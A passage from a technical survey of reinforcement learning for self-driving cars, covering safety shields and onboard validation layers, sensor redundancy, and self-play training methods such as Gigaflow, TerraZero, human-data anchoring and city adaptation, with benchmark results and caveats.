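| Uses the closest safe action | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

The collisions with the one-step shields all came after moments when no available action met the shield's conditions. A car that detected the danger one step ahead was sometimes already too close to stop. The shields that planned a full stop also improved traffic flow, partly because cars that crashed had to restart on a new route.

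The team then fine-tuned ten policies with the shield active and used them to replace 1,264 cars and vans that a drone had recorded on the roundabout. There were no collisions over 115 kilometres, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. The ride was rougher, with about four times the jerk of human driving.

Most of the time savings came from entering the roundabout sooner. Human drivers had an even chance of entering ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.89 seconds away, compared with 1.39 seconds for the policies. The shield has no rule for right of way, so in one case a car that had priority had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in. That was safe because every car ran the shield and broadcast its route. Human drivers would do neither, so the result does not show that the shield would work in mixed traffic. The recordings also left out periods with pedestrians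 or cyclists.

### When a policy relies on its shield

Training with a shield may make a policy depend on it. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating towards a stopped car at either 1 or 3 m/s², and the shield turns both into hard braking. Both proposals earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer one or to brake by itself. If the shield later fails, the policy may drive into the car. Even when the shield works, repeated overrides can make the driving jerky.

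Oh and colleagues reply that a policy can rely on a shield without performing worse. A perfect shield, in their analysis, intervenes only when an action would lead to a situation where failure may become unavoidable. They prove that the best policy trained with this shield gets as much long-run reward as the best safe policy, as long as the car always drives with the same shield. No one has a perfect shield for city streets, because whether a crash is avoidable depends partly on what human drivers do. The proof also does not guarantee safety if the shield fails.

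Xu and colleagues instead reduce the policy's reliance on the shield by penalising it whenever the shield changes its action, in proportion to the size of the change. The two proposals above would then earn less than braking that the shield leaves unchanged. After fine-tuning, the policies' collision rate with the shield switched off fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, and the share of their actions that the shield changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%. More cars reached their exits than before, so the policies did not become safer by driving less. There were no collisions during fine-tuning, whereas policies fine-tuned without a shield on the original reward collided 2.29 times per kilometre.

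### Checks on the vehicle and faulty perception

A developer can also run the check as a separate program on the car. DriveRL's test-time search compares several actions before the car moves and looks for the best one, but it cannot reject them all. Waymo describes a system that can reject a plan. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), a separate onboard validation layer verifies the driving model's trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that this layer is itself based on AI. It checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop".

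These are the company's own descriptions. Neither post reports how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how often it is wrong, or what the car does after a rejection. A layer that uses machine learning also has no proof like the one for RSS, unless its learned parts only supply information to fixed rules.

Any of these checks can fail if the car's perception is wrong. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, a shield will approve a path through that pedestrian. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, acknowledges that its filter can pass a dangerous path if the driving model has missed an object, because the filter relies on that model's view of the road ahead. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but the December post says that the objects and road features used for validation come from the same model that generates the trajectories. If that model misses an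 object, the error could therefore affect both the plan and the check.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems be able to detect every object. Suppose each system misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 31,600. If the failures are independent, both will miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours, which is the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set for fatal crashes. But if heavy rain or an unusual object makes the second system fail in 1% of the hours when the first one does, joint failures become about 300 times more common.

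## Training against copies of the same policy

Every safeguard in the last section depends on assumptions about other drivers. RSS assumes a limit on how hard the car in front can brake, and the roundabout shield assumed that all the cars would brake together. A policy also learns what to expect from other drivers from the traffic it trains in. The two kinds of simulated traffic that take little compute give it poor expectations, because replayed cars never react and IDM cars brake for anything ahead of them. Neither kind becomes harder to drive in as the policy improves.

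In *self-play*, copies of the policy control the other road users. At first they all drive almost at random and crash. As they become competent, each faces traffic that merges, queues and competes for gaps, without anyone having to write rules for how the other road users behave. Self-play also produced programs that play Go and chess better than any human.

### One network, many drivers

At each step the simulator builds a separate observation for every car, centred on that car. The network then chooses an action for each of them:

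aᵢ ~ π( · | oᵢ, gᵢ, wᵢ )

Here oᵢ is what car i observes, gᵢ is its destination and wᵢ is its set of reward weights. The simulator moves all the cars at once and gives each one its own reward. PPO updates the network using the pooled experience of all the cars, and every car drives with the updated network in the next round.

A world with 100 cars therefore yields 100 drives' worth of experience, compared with one when the other cars are replayed. This matters because the simulator no longer limits training speed. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* used a simulator capable of more than a million steps a second, but training ran at about 46,000 steps a second on one modest graphics card because the network had to choose the actions and then learn from them. Training still completed 1.5 billion steps in nine hours.

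The cars share a network, so a car that could see its neighbours' destinations and reward weights could predict their behaviour almost perfectly. Self-play systems usually hide both, so the policy has to judge from position and speed what an approaching car will do. Because each car's reward covers only its own driving, a car that forces another to brake hard is not penalised unless they collide.

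### How Gigaflow trains

The largest published experiment of this kind is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple. They stretched, sheared and reflected eight base maps, with 136 km of lanes in total, into 128 variants. Each world holds between 1 and 150 road users, which travel from random starting points to random destinations, some passing through up to three waypoints. The road users range from 0.8 to 7 metres in length, so the same network learns to move as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or a lorry. Their acceleration, top speed and response to the controls also vary from one drive to the next.

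The traffic lights are deliberately unreliable. Each has its own random timing, some are missing, and in a fifth of drives none of them work. The policy therefore has to check for cross traffic even when its own light is green, because the cross traffic may not have a red one.

Eight graphics cards run 38,400 of these worlds at once. A full run covers a trillion steps and 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. The team estimates that training costs less than $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for a full run.

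Most of that driving contributes almost nothing to training. When a car follows an empty straight road, the value network predicts the return correctly, so the advantage is close to zero and PPO barely changes the policy. Gigaflow therefore discards every step whose advantage, ignoring sign, is below 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of the steps and raises training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. In a comparison at about 30% of the full compute, the policy trained without the filter levelled off at a much lower score on CARLA's LAV routes, and up to 5% of simulated drives ran out of time.

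As crashes became rare, simulator bugs caused many of those that remained. The simulator recorded some cars as leaving the road when they crossed gaps of less than a millimetre between neighbouring lanes in the map files. The team repeatedly trained a policy, watched videos of its crashes and fixed the bugs they found.

### Which skills appeared when

At several stages of training, the team tested the policy on a blocked motorway, where cars in several lanes have to merge into one. The same policy drove every car.

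| Training steps | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Drove forward and avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through |
| 5 billion | Began to merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10 billion | Sometimes merged from the leftmost lane |
| 100 billion | All got through, with no incidents |

A harder test closed some roads so that three streams of traffic had to merge without lights. Early in training, policies could make only the right turn. It took a trillion steps before all the cars got through reliably, and by then the policy had also learned the unprotected left turn and the U-turn. Basic collision avoidance took about a thousandth as many steps as reliable negotiation, so a self-play run that stops after a few billion steps may look competent on open roads but still fail where drivers have to work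 out who goes first.

The finished policy also planned further ahead than one might expect from a system with no search and no memory of earlier moments. It took another route when the researchers blocked its original one 156 metres ahead, and it overtook a scripted car that stopped unexpectedly in front of it.

### Gigaflow on the benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training. It averaged a driving score of 94.7 over three sets of CARLA routes, against 88.3 for the best earlier system, a hand-written driver that also knew the true positions of other road users. Gigaflow had trained on distorted versions of CARLA's towns, so those streets were not entirely new to it. On nuPlan's Val14 scenes it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner in the comparison.

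The table shows the results on Waymax, with its 44,097 eight-second scenes:

| Driver | Scenes with a collision | Scenes where the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 0.61% | 0.32% |
| Imitation learning | 4.59% | 1.11% |
| Earlier reinforcement learner | 6.50% | 3.74% |
| Gigaflow | 0.43% | 0.43% |

The two other learned policies were baselines that came with the simulator, so they were not very hard to beat. Matching the recorded human path is more impressive, although Gigaflow received the human driver's final position as one of its goals.

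The team watched all the collisions on nuPlan and Waymax and sorted them by cause. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Nine were unavoidable, for example because a road user appeared inside the car. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving away, and in two another driver ran a red light. Of the 187 collisions on Waymax, 56% were caused by IDM cars doing things like swerving into the policy's car, and 42% happened in scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. That left five the policy could have avoided. On CARLA, a third of the infractions were gridlocks caused by the simulator's own traffic, and a fifth involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road. The developers classified their own policy's collisions, but they published the videos.

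The scenes in these tests come from recordings of human traffic, but IDM controls the other vehicles once a scene starts. In Waymax it moves them along the paths that people drove, and in nuPlan along the centre of a lane. None of them hesitates, bluffs or waves anyone through, so the abstract is too generous in describing the tests as driving "amidst human drivers". The results show that a policy trained against copies of itself can cope with simple traffic it has never met, which is a real achievement, but they are weak evidence that it can cope with human drivers.

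### How human is the driving?

A separate benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, measures realism. It starts from about one second of recorded traffic, lets the policy control the scene for the next eight, and checks how probable the real outcome was among the simulated ones. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recorded human driving, 0.66 for the best imitation model in the comparison, and 0.50 for a policy that kept every road user stationary. Because the stationary policy already scores 0.50, Gigaflow is a little over halfway from that baseline to human driving.

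Much of the policy's score comes from rarely crashing or leaving the road, which people also rarely do. It did worst on choice of speed, scoring 0.26 against 0.56 for human drivers and more than 0.4 for most of the imitation models. This weakness matters at junctions, where people judge one another's intentions largely from speed.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

When Gigaflow's policy drove among copies of itself, it averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that American drivers cover about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and that a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco found as many as one crash per 24,800 km. Those figures make the policy look between 4 and 120 times safer than people, but the comparison does not hold, because the team had changed the traffic for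 this test:

- Every driver was a copy, and all of them had the highest collision penalty. In training, that penalty varied from driver to driver and some had almost none.
- There were 50 cars in each world, where training had up to 150 road users, and nothing as small as a pedestrian.
- The cars chose an action 15 times a second, up from about 3 in training, and no longer moved with random error.
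- Each car perceived the vehicles as 10 cm larger on every side than they were, which added a safety margin.
- The traffic lights worked normally.

In Gigaflow's simulation, no driver is drunk, distracted or in a hurry, and every driver gives way under the same circumstances. Human crash rates come from driving among other people, and many of those crashes begin with someone else's mistake. The comparison favours humans in one way, because Gigaflow counted every contact and every departure from the road while the police learn of only some crashes, but this difference is too small to make the comparison fair.

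The Waymax results suggest how much the policy's safety depends on the surrounding traffic. The scenes add up to 98 hours of driving, so 187 collisions amount to one every half an hour, and the five avoidable ones to one every 20 hours. Among cautious copies of itself, the policy drove for about 153,000 hours without an incident. The Waymax scenes contain many merges and unprotected turns, and five collisions are too few for a precise rate. Even so, a gap of several thousand times is hard to explain unless the 3 million kilometres depended mostly on the other vehicles being cautious copies.

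### Self-play on recorded streets

Gigaflow uses synthetic traffic, while *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded Waymo scenes. Each car starts where a real car did and has nine seconds to reach the place where that car ended up. One small network of about 50,000 parameters controls up to 64 cars at once, and each car's observations are limited to a 50-metre radius. Training for two billion steps took 24 hours on one graphics card.

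On 10,000 scenes that the policy had not seen, 99.8% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Leading imitation models collide in 5% to 6% of scenes. Once the policy had trained on at least 10,000 different scenes, it did as well on new scenes as on the ones it trained on.

These averages include many cars that started right next to their goals and only had to stay put. Without them, 99.4% reached their goals and 0.5% collided. About 9% of scenes still contained at least one failure, usually involving a single car, and the researchers estimated roughly one crash every 30 minutes. The worst scenes were at junctions, on fast roads and in crowded traffic, where one driver has to let another pass. Some cars with distant goals squeezed through gaps because the nine seconds were running out. The simulator had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

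The policy did poorly on unfamiliar tasks but learned them quickly. When the researchers moved the goals in 13 scenes to positions behind the cars, the share of goals it reached fell from 100% to 54%. Fifteen minutes of extra training brought it back to 100%, though this was on the same 13 scenes.

### TerraZero

*TerraZero*, which the simulation company Applied Intuition released in July 2026, adds much of what Gigaflow leaves out. Gigaflow uses the same motion formula for every road user, so its lorries move like long cars. TerraZero has separate formulas for pedestrians, cyclists, cars and lorries, and the one for lorries includes the sideways forces on the tyres. It takes street layouts from nuPlan, Waymo and CARLA but doesn't use recorded driving. It adds parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. Scripted planners drive some of the other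 vehicles.

The simulator enforces rules on red lights, stop signs and driving direction, and can stop or remove a car that breaks one. For vehicles, the penalty for running a red light is 3 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. The collision penalty has the same speed term, but its base value varies between drivers from 0 to 3. Every simulated driver is therefore penalised for running red lights, unlike some in Gigaflow, but many are penalised less for a collision than for running a red light at the same speed.

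The team trained one policy to drive cars and tested it on nuPlan's Val14 scenes and on InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes to nuPlan scenes. SPDM is a rule-based planner that compares candidate paths at each step. Its developers tested it with 15 and with 60 paths.

| Planner | Val14, IDM traffic | InterPlan, 80 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 42 |
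| SPDM, 15 paths | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| SPDM, 60 paths | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | – |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 70.9 |

TerraZero has a large lead on InterPlan and kept it on a bigger set of 335 scenes, scoring 71.3 against 61.8 for the best earlier learned planner. The policy seldom crashed there, but its weakest point was progress, as it often failed to get far enough. The team attributes the lead to training on similar hazards, so it is better evidence that practice works than that the policy can handle hazards missing from its training. TerraZero also used different reward weights for each benchmark, chosen after training. This is less work than retraining, but it means the policy was partly tuned for each test, as SPDM was.

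The Val14 scores do not distinguish self-play from other methods. DriveRL, which trained among replayed and IDM cars, scored 94.3 on the same test. In *DriveZero*, Xiaomi's researchers also tried a version of DriveRL with up to ten copies of the policy in each scene. After twice as many updates, this version averaged 93.1 over six nuPlan tests, against 93.0 for the original. Three other self-play versions scored about 92.3. nuPlan's traffic either replays recordings or follows IDM, so a policy that has learned to negotiate has little chance to show it.

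TerraZero can drive on the left without having trained on left-hand traffic. A policy trained only on American streets scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The policy observes the direction of each nearby piece of road and loses reward for driving against it, so it learned to follow the lane rather than to keep right. Each score comes from about 100 scenes, none of which tests whether the policy follows local customs about giving way. Gigaflow's training included reflected maps, which turn a town with right-hand traffic into one with left-hand traffic. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) instead runs self-play on the unfamiliar city's own map.

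A second TerraZero network drives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together. It scored 0.632 on the realism test, and Gigaflow scored 0.619. On a newer version of the test, self-play produced safer but less human-like driving than the best imitation model. The network's vehicles collided in 0.6% of cases, compared with 6% for the imitation model. But the closest of its 32 attempts at each scene was on average 6.1 metres from the real vehicle's trajectory, while the imitation model's closest attempt was 1.5 metres away.

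### Conventions that only copies share

Some differences from human driving are harmless, but others are dangerous at a junction. Suppose a car turning left meets a car going straight, and each can go or wait. The table gives invented rewards, with the turning car's listed first.

| | Straight car goes | Straight car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Turning car goes** | −1, −1 | 1, 0.9 |
| **Turning car waits** | 0.9, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

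Two conventions are stable. Either the straight car goes first, as the law requires in most places, or the turning car does. Each copy of the policy is sometimes the turning car and sometimes the straight one, so it averages 0.95 under both conventions. Self-play therefore does not favor the legal convention, and chance events early in training may decide which one the policy learns.

If a policy that learned "turning car first" drives among people who follow the law, both cars go when it turns left, and it gets −1. When it drives straight, both wait and it gets 0.5. Its average falls from 0.95 to −0.25, and nothing in its training record predicts this drop. The problem hardly arises in chess or Go, where players need no shared conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that most of the successes of self-play come from games of that kind.

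This happened with the Tartu policies, which Sisask and colleagues built on Gigaflow's design without matching its results. In 59% of test scenarios, cars on the main road gave way to cars facing a stop line. Rules in the reward, such as TerraZero's penalty for ignoring a stop sign, settle some of these cases. Many others, like who goes first where a parked van narrows the street, depend on custom. Only tests against unfamiliar drivers can reveal the conventions a policy has learned.

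### Relying on others to give way

Copies of a policy trained with a high collision penalty nearly always brake to avoid a crash. A policy trained among them can learn that pulling out in front of other cars is safe, and then do so in front of a driver who is looking at a phone and won't brake.

Gigaflow counters this by adding impaired drivers. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally cannot see any other vehicle, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. Their policy gets no signal that they are impaired, so they drive normally between these lapses and other cars cannot identify them in advance. The team leaves their experience out of the training data so that the network learns to cope with these drivers without imitating them. The random reward weights also help, because a nearby car with a low collision penalty may not brake.

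TerraZero relies more on its scripted traffic. Some vehicles follow IDM in a default, assertive or cautious mode, and can switch modes partway through a drive. Others follow a planner like PDM-Closed. These vehicles don't behave like the policy, so they also disrupt conventions that only work between copies. But their range of behavior is narrow. Even an assertive IDM car brakes for whatever is directly in front of it, and it yields more reliably than many human drivers.

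### When everyone changes at once

Training can also become unstable. PPO updates the policy using data from the last round of driving, when every other car was using the old version. After the update, the other cars drive differently, so an action that was right may now be wrong. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*.

A small change in the traffic can reverse which action PPO favors. In the Tartu reward, a car that forces its way through a gap might gain one waypoint, worth 0.25, and might lose 4.0 if it crashes. If it crashes whenever the oncoming car fails to yield, and oncoming cars yield 96% of the time, the average gain is 0.96 × 0.25 − 0.04 × 4.0 = 0.08, so PPO makes forcing through more likely. If the same update lowers the rate of yielding to 92%, the average becomes −0.09, and the next update has to make forcing through less likely again. PPO's clipping does not prevent this,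 because it begins to act when the probability of an action has changed by 20%, and here the probability of yielding has changed by about 4%.

PPO discards old data, which helps because experience from many rounds ago shows how other cars drove under outdated versions of the policy. TerraZero adds two corrections. One reduces the weight of a recorded action if the updated policy has become less likely to choose it, which keeps the advantage estimates closer to how the car drives now. The other continually rescales the value network's targets as typical returns grow or shrink, which limits how much a change in traffic disrupts the network's predictions.

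Another approach is to keep the policy close to a fixed model of human driving, as *SPACeR* does. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* credits this anchoring with making training more stable. A policy that stays near the model changes less from one update to the next, and so do the copies of it that drive the other cars. Anchoring also pulls the copies towards human conventions, but it requires recordings of human driving, which self-play otherwise doesn't need.

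## Making the policy drive well among people

Self-play policies get their best safety figures when copies of themselves drive the other cars. Cornelisse and colleagues measured their 0.44% collision rate this way in 2025, and Gigaflow's figure of 3 million kilometres between incidents also came from such a test. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a self-play policy among unfamiliar drivers.

### One policy in eight kinds of traffic

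The test used 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings, chosen by a formula that gave the most weight to the number of road users whose paths crossed the test car's path. The planner being tested drove this car, and a traffic model drove the other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths, and there were no traffic lights or stop signs.

The eight kinds of traffic were replayed human drivers, IDM cars, copies of the self-play policy, cars driven by SMART (a network that imitates human driving), cars driven by a reward-conditioned network in aggressive, normal and cautious settings, and a mixture of those three settings. The self-play policy had trained for 100 billion steps, rewarded only for reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The table compares the self-play policy, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed and a hybrid of the two in every kind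 of traffic except the mixture.

| Other vehicles | At-fault collisions: self-play | PDM-Closed | Hybrid | Reached goal: self-play | PDM-Closed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 97% | 31% | 95% |
| Aggressive | 3.6% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 79% | 21% | 74% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 80% | 25% | 77% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 82% | 31% | 84% |
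| Normal | 5.0% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 74% | 14% | 67% |
| Cautious | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 70% | 9% | 60% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 3.1% | 11.5% | 64% | 21% | 70% |

The self-play policy caused about 40 times as many collisions among replayed human drivers as among its copies. Replayed drivers cannot brake to avoid a crash, so live drivers would have prevented some of those collisions. The rows with reactive traffic are better evidence of a fault in the policy, and there it caused seven to ten times as many collisions as among its copies. The policy crashed at least as often among cautious drivers, who sometimes waited at a junction for the whole scene, so the collisions did not depend on aggressive traffic.

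More training did not close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at intervals up to 100 billion steps, and its collision rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times its rate among copies of itself, with no steady improvement. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap.

PDM-Closed caused few collisions among replayed drivers but reached its goal in only a fifth of the scenes. It cannot change lanes and tends to wait. The hybrid uses PDM-Closed when at least one of that planner's 15 candidate paths is acceptable. When every path would cause a crash, leave the road or make no progress, it simulates each of the self-play policy's eight most probable actions for one second and takes the best one.

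On an overall score that also covers comfort and lane keeping, the hybrid came first in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. Among replayed drivers it scored 52, compared with 37 for the self-play policy and 21 for PDM-Closed. Simulating further ahead lowered the hybrid's scores on the difficult scenes. The researchers attribute this to the simulated cars not reacting to the policy, which makes the hybrid too cautious. The hybrid filters out some of the policy's bad actions, but the policy still acts as if other drivers behave like copies of itself, and an at-fault collision rate of 11.5% is high.

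### Why self-play misses human conventions

In the left-turn example, "straight car first" and "turning car first" earned the same reward. Suppose a town has ten such situations, each with two workable conventions. All 1,024 combinations avoid crashes if everyone follows the same one. Human drivers in the town mostly follow one combination, but the reward doesn't favor it, so self-play can settle on any of the others.

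Cornelisse and colleagues measured this drift in 2026 by comparing a self-play policy during training with a model of human driving. The policy became good at reaching its goals, but its choices moved further from the human ones throughout training.

Discounting biases the policy towards haste. The goals in this experiment were the places where recorded drivers ended up after nine seconds or less. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the reward for arriving is worth 0.40 after nine seconds and 0.68 after 3.8 seconds, which was the policy's average time. The reward had no term for speed limits, so the policy rushed, swerving around other cars and driving through narrow gaps. Among copies of itself, which drove the same way, it still collided in only 1.0% of cases.

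Researchers had seen this problem in games. Programs trained by self-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in the negotiation game Diplomacy developed conventions that worked badly with human partners. One remedy was to penalise a program for straying from a model of human play. Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky applied this penalty to driving in 2024, but their simulator ran at only 2,000 steps a second. Training took five days and covered 140 million steps in 200 scenes.

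### Half an hour of human driving

The 2026 experiment of Cornelisse and colleagues used 20 billion steps. It has two stages. An imitation network called the *anchor* first learns to predict what a human driver would do. Its training data come only from the cars that made Waymo's recordings, with expert drivers at the wheel, because the recorded paths of surrounding cars are less accurate. The anchor then stays fixed while a new policy learns from scratch by self-play, with the sparse reward of +1 and −1. Training lowers the sum

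L = L_PPO + β · E[ D(h ‖ π) ], with D(h ‖ π) = Σₐ h(a|o) · ln( h(a|o) / π(a|o) )

L_PPO is the usual PPO objective with its sign reversed. The anchor gives action a the probability h(a|o), and the policy gives it π(a|o). D, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. E averages over the situations the policy itself gets into, and the weight β is 0.075.

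Suppose the anchor starts a left turn with a probability of 0.1 and waits with a probability of 0.9. A policy with the same probabilities has no penalty. One that starts the turn half the time has D = 0.37, and one that starts it 90% of the time has D = 1.76. Multiplying by β gives penalties of 0.03 and 0.13. A large enough gain in reward can outweigh them, but when two conventions earn the same reward, even a small penalty favours the human one.

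This may be why a poor anchor is good enough. The anchor trained on 30 minutes of driving reached its goal without an incident in only 37% of scenes when it drove by itself, but the policy trained with it did so in 97%. Cornelisse and colleagues caution that they do not fully understand how the anchor produces this effect.

They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes among replayed human drivers. They compared the policies with versions of SMART that had some extra closed-loop training.

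| Training | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached goal with no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
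| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring the policy to 30 minutes of human driving cut its at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a model trained to imitate 52 days of human driving. But the anchored policy left the road more than twice as often as the policy trained without human data, so the share of drives with no incident hardly changed.

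With ten minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell but total collisions rose. Collisions that were not the policy's fault (total minus at-fault) rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. One likely reason is that anchored policies drive more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to reach a goal, and the replayed cars behind them cannot brake. Live drivers would avoid many of these crashes. With 30 hours of data, the not-at-fault rate was back to 0.6%.

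The crashes also became less severe. Without human data, 23% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. With the anchor, 2% did. In the videos, anchored policies kept longer following distances, cut in less and yielded at junctions.

The advantage shrank on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. Policies anchored to at least 30 minutes of driving caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of attempts, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone. The imitation model trained on 52 days caused collisions in 2.7%, so its disadvantage had almost disappeared. When IDM controlled the other vehicles in the same scenes, anchoring lowered the rate only from 3.8% to between 2.2% and 3.6%.

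The 30 minutes include only the driving that the anchor copied. Self-play also used the maps, starting positions and final positions from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, taken from 125 hours of traffic. A developer without such recordings would need another source of realistic starting points and destinations.

### A large model as the anchor

*SPACeR*, by contrast, uses a large anchor, a network of 3.2 million parameters trained on Waymo's full set of recordings. The anchor receives the state of the whole scene, while the policy, with about 65,000 parameters, receives only what its own car could observe. During training, the policy gets an extra reward at each step, equal to the logarithm of the probability that the anchor gave to the policy's action, and a divergence penalty.

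The penalty runs in the opposite direction from the one Cornelisse and colleagues used. *SPACeR* uses D(π ‖ h), which weights each action by how often the policy takes it, where theirs weights it by how often the anchor does. The difference matters when the policy and the anchor disagree, as in these two invented cases:

| Situation | D(h ‖ π) | D(π ‖ h) |
|---|---|---|
| People go half the time; the policy goes 1% of the time | 1.61 | 0.64 |
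| People go 1% of the time; the policy goes half the time | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The SPACeR penalty penalizes a policy more for doing something people almost never do, while the other penalizes it more for leaving out something people often do. Neither group compared the two directions.

SPACeR scored 0.741 on Waymo's realism test, between self-play without an anchor (0.710) and the best imitation model (0.766). The closest of its simulated attempts was on average 4.1 metres from the real path, compared with 12.7 for self-play without an anchor and 1.5 for that imitation model. Its small policy also simulated traffic about ten times as fast as the imitation models, which makes it useful for driving other cars in tests.

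Almost all of the gain came from the divergence penalty. With the reward for probable actions and no penalty, realism was 0.69, slightly worse than with neither. That reward pushes the policy towards the most probable action, whereas different people in the same situation act differently. The size of the anchor mattered much less. An anchor with 300,000 parameters scored only 0.64 for realism, but the policy trained with it reached 0.73. A weak anchor was also enough to guide the policy in the experiment with 30 minutes of data, where the policy learned most of its skill through practice.

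### Mixing drivers in one scene

Training can also include human habits by replaying recorded human behavior in the surrounding traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only in this replayed human traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, fewer than any anchored policy, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes when copies of the policy drove the other cars. Policies did best in the kind of traffic they had trained in, which suggests training with several kinds at once.

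The simulator in *DriveZero* can assign each vehicle in a scene its own driver, so replayed cars, IDM cars and copies of the policy can share a street. A policy trained among all of them cannot rely on other cars behaving in any one way.

Adding copies of the policy had not raised Xiaomi's nuPlan scores, but the company still chose self-play for its real cars because replayed and IDM traffic does not respond as real drivers do. That judgement is reasonable, though the nuPlan scores are not evidence for or against it. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest a different mixture, in which the anchor sometimes drives the other cars.

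### Adapting to a new city

Driving conventions also differ from place to place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* describes NOMAD, a method for adapting a policy to a city with no recorded human driving. The researchers first trained a policy to imitate 3,200 scenes of human driving in Boston. They then generated traffic on a map of Singapore, choosing starting points and destinations based on the lane layout, speed limits and typical traffic density. The policy trained there by self-play for 1 billion steps, with a D(h ‖ π) penalty that kept it close to the Boston policy.

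They tested it in Singapore scenes, with the policy driving every vehicle.

| Policy | Reached goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in Boston, no adaptation | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
| Self-play in Singapore from scratch | 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover versions saved at different points in training, so developers can choose one with higher success or one with higher realism. Both imitation policies trained on little data, so the table does not show that NOMAD would beat a company's imitation model trained on thousands of hours of driving. NOMAD's gains depended heavily on practising on the right map, as the same training in Boston traffic gave much smaller gains in Singapore.

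Most of the improvement came from learning the roads. The share of cars that left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share that collided fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so a policy from Boston must relearn a lot about lanes before it can learn local driving habits.

In one test of driving conventions, the other cars replayed recorded human paths. NOMAD reached its goals less often than among copies of itself, but still far more often than the unadapted policy. The researchers explain that manoeuvres such as merging had worked when other cars made room but failed when they did not.

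They also trained five copies of NOMAD separately, with different random numbers, and paired each with the others. Pairs from different training runs did as well as pairs from the same run, with both succeeding 88.5% of the time for one saved version. The five policies had therefore not developed private conventions, but this may be because they all started from the same Boston policy, trained to stay near it, and so shared Boston's conventions. The researchers acknowledge that a map does not capture local driving culture, and their realism score does not directly measure signalling, horn use or courtesy gestures.

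### Human data or more scale

Gigaflow's developers used no recordings of human driving. They relied on a trillion training steps, varied reward weights and impaired drivers to prepare the policy for unfamiliar drivers. This approach can create as many rare situations as a developer wants. Distelzweig and colleagues accept that varied rewards at Gigaflow's scale produce robust policies.

At a tenth of that scale, varied rewards made little difference. At its normal setting, the reward-conditioned network caused collisions in 3.7% of difficult scenes among IDM cars, compared with 4.0% for the policy trained with a simple fixed reward. Gigaflow's code is not public, and the benchmark did not include its policy, so it is unknown whether ten times the training would have closed the gap in all eight kinds of traffic.

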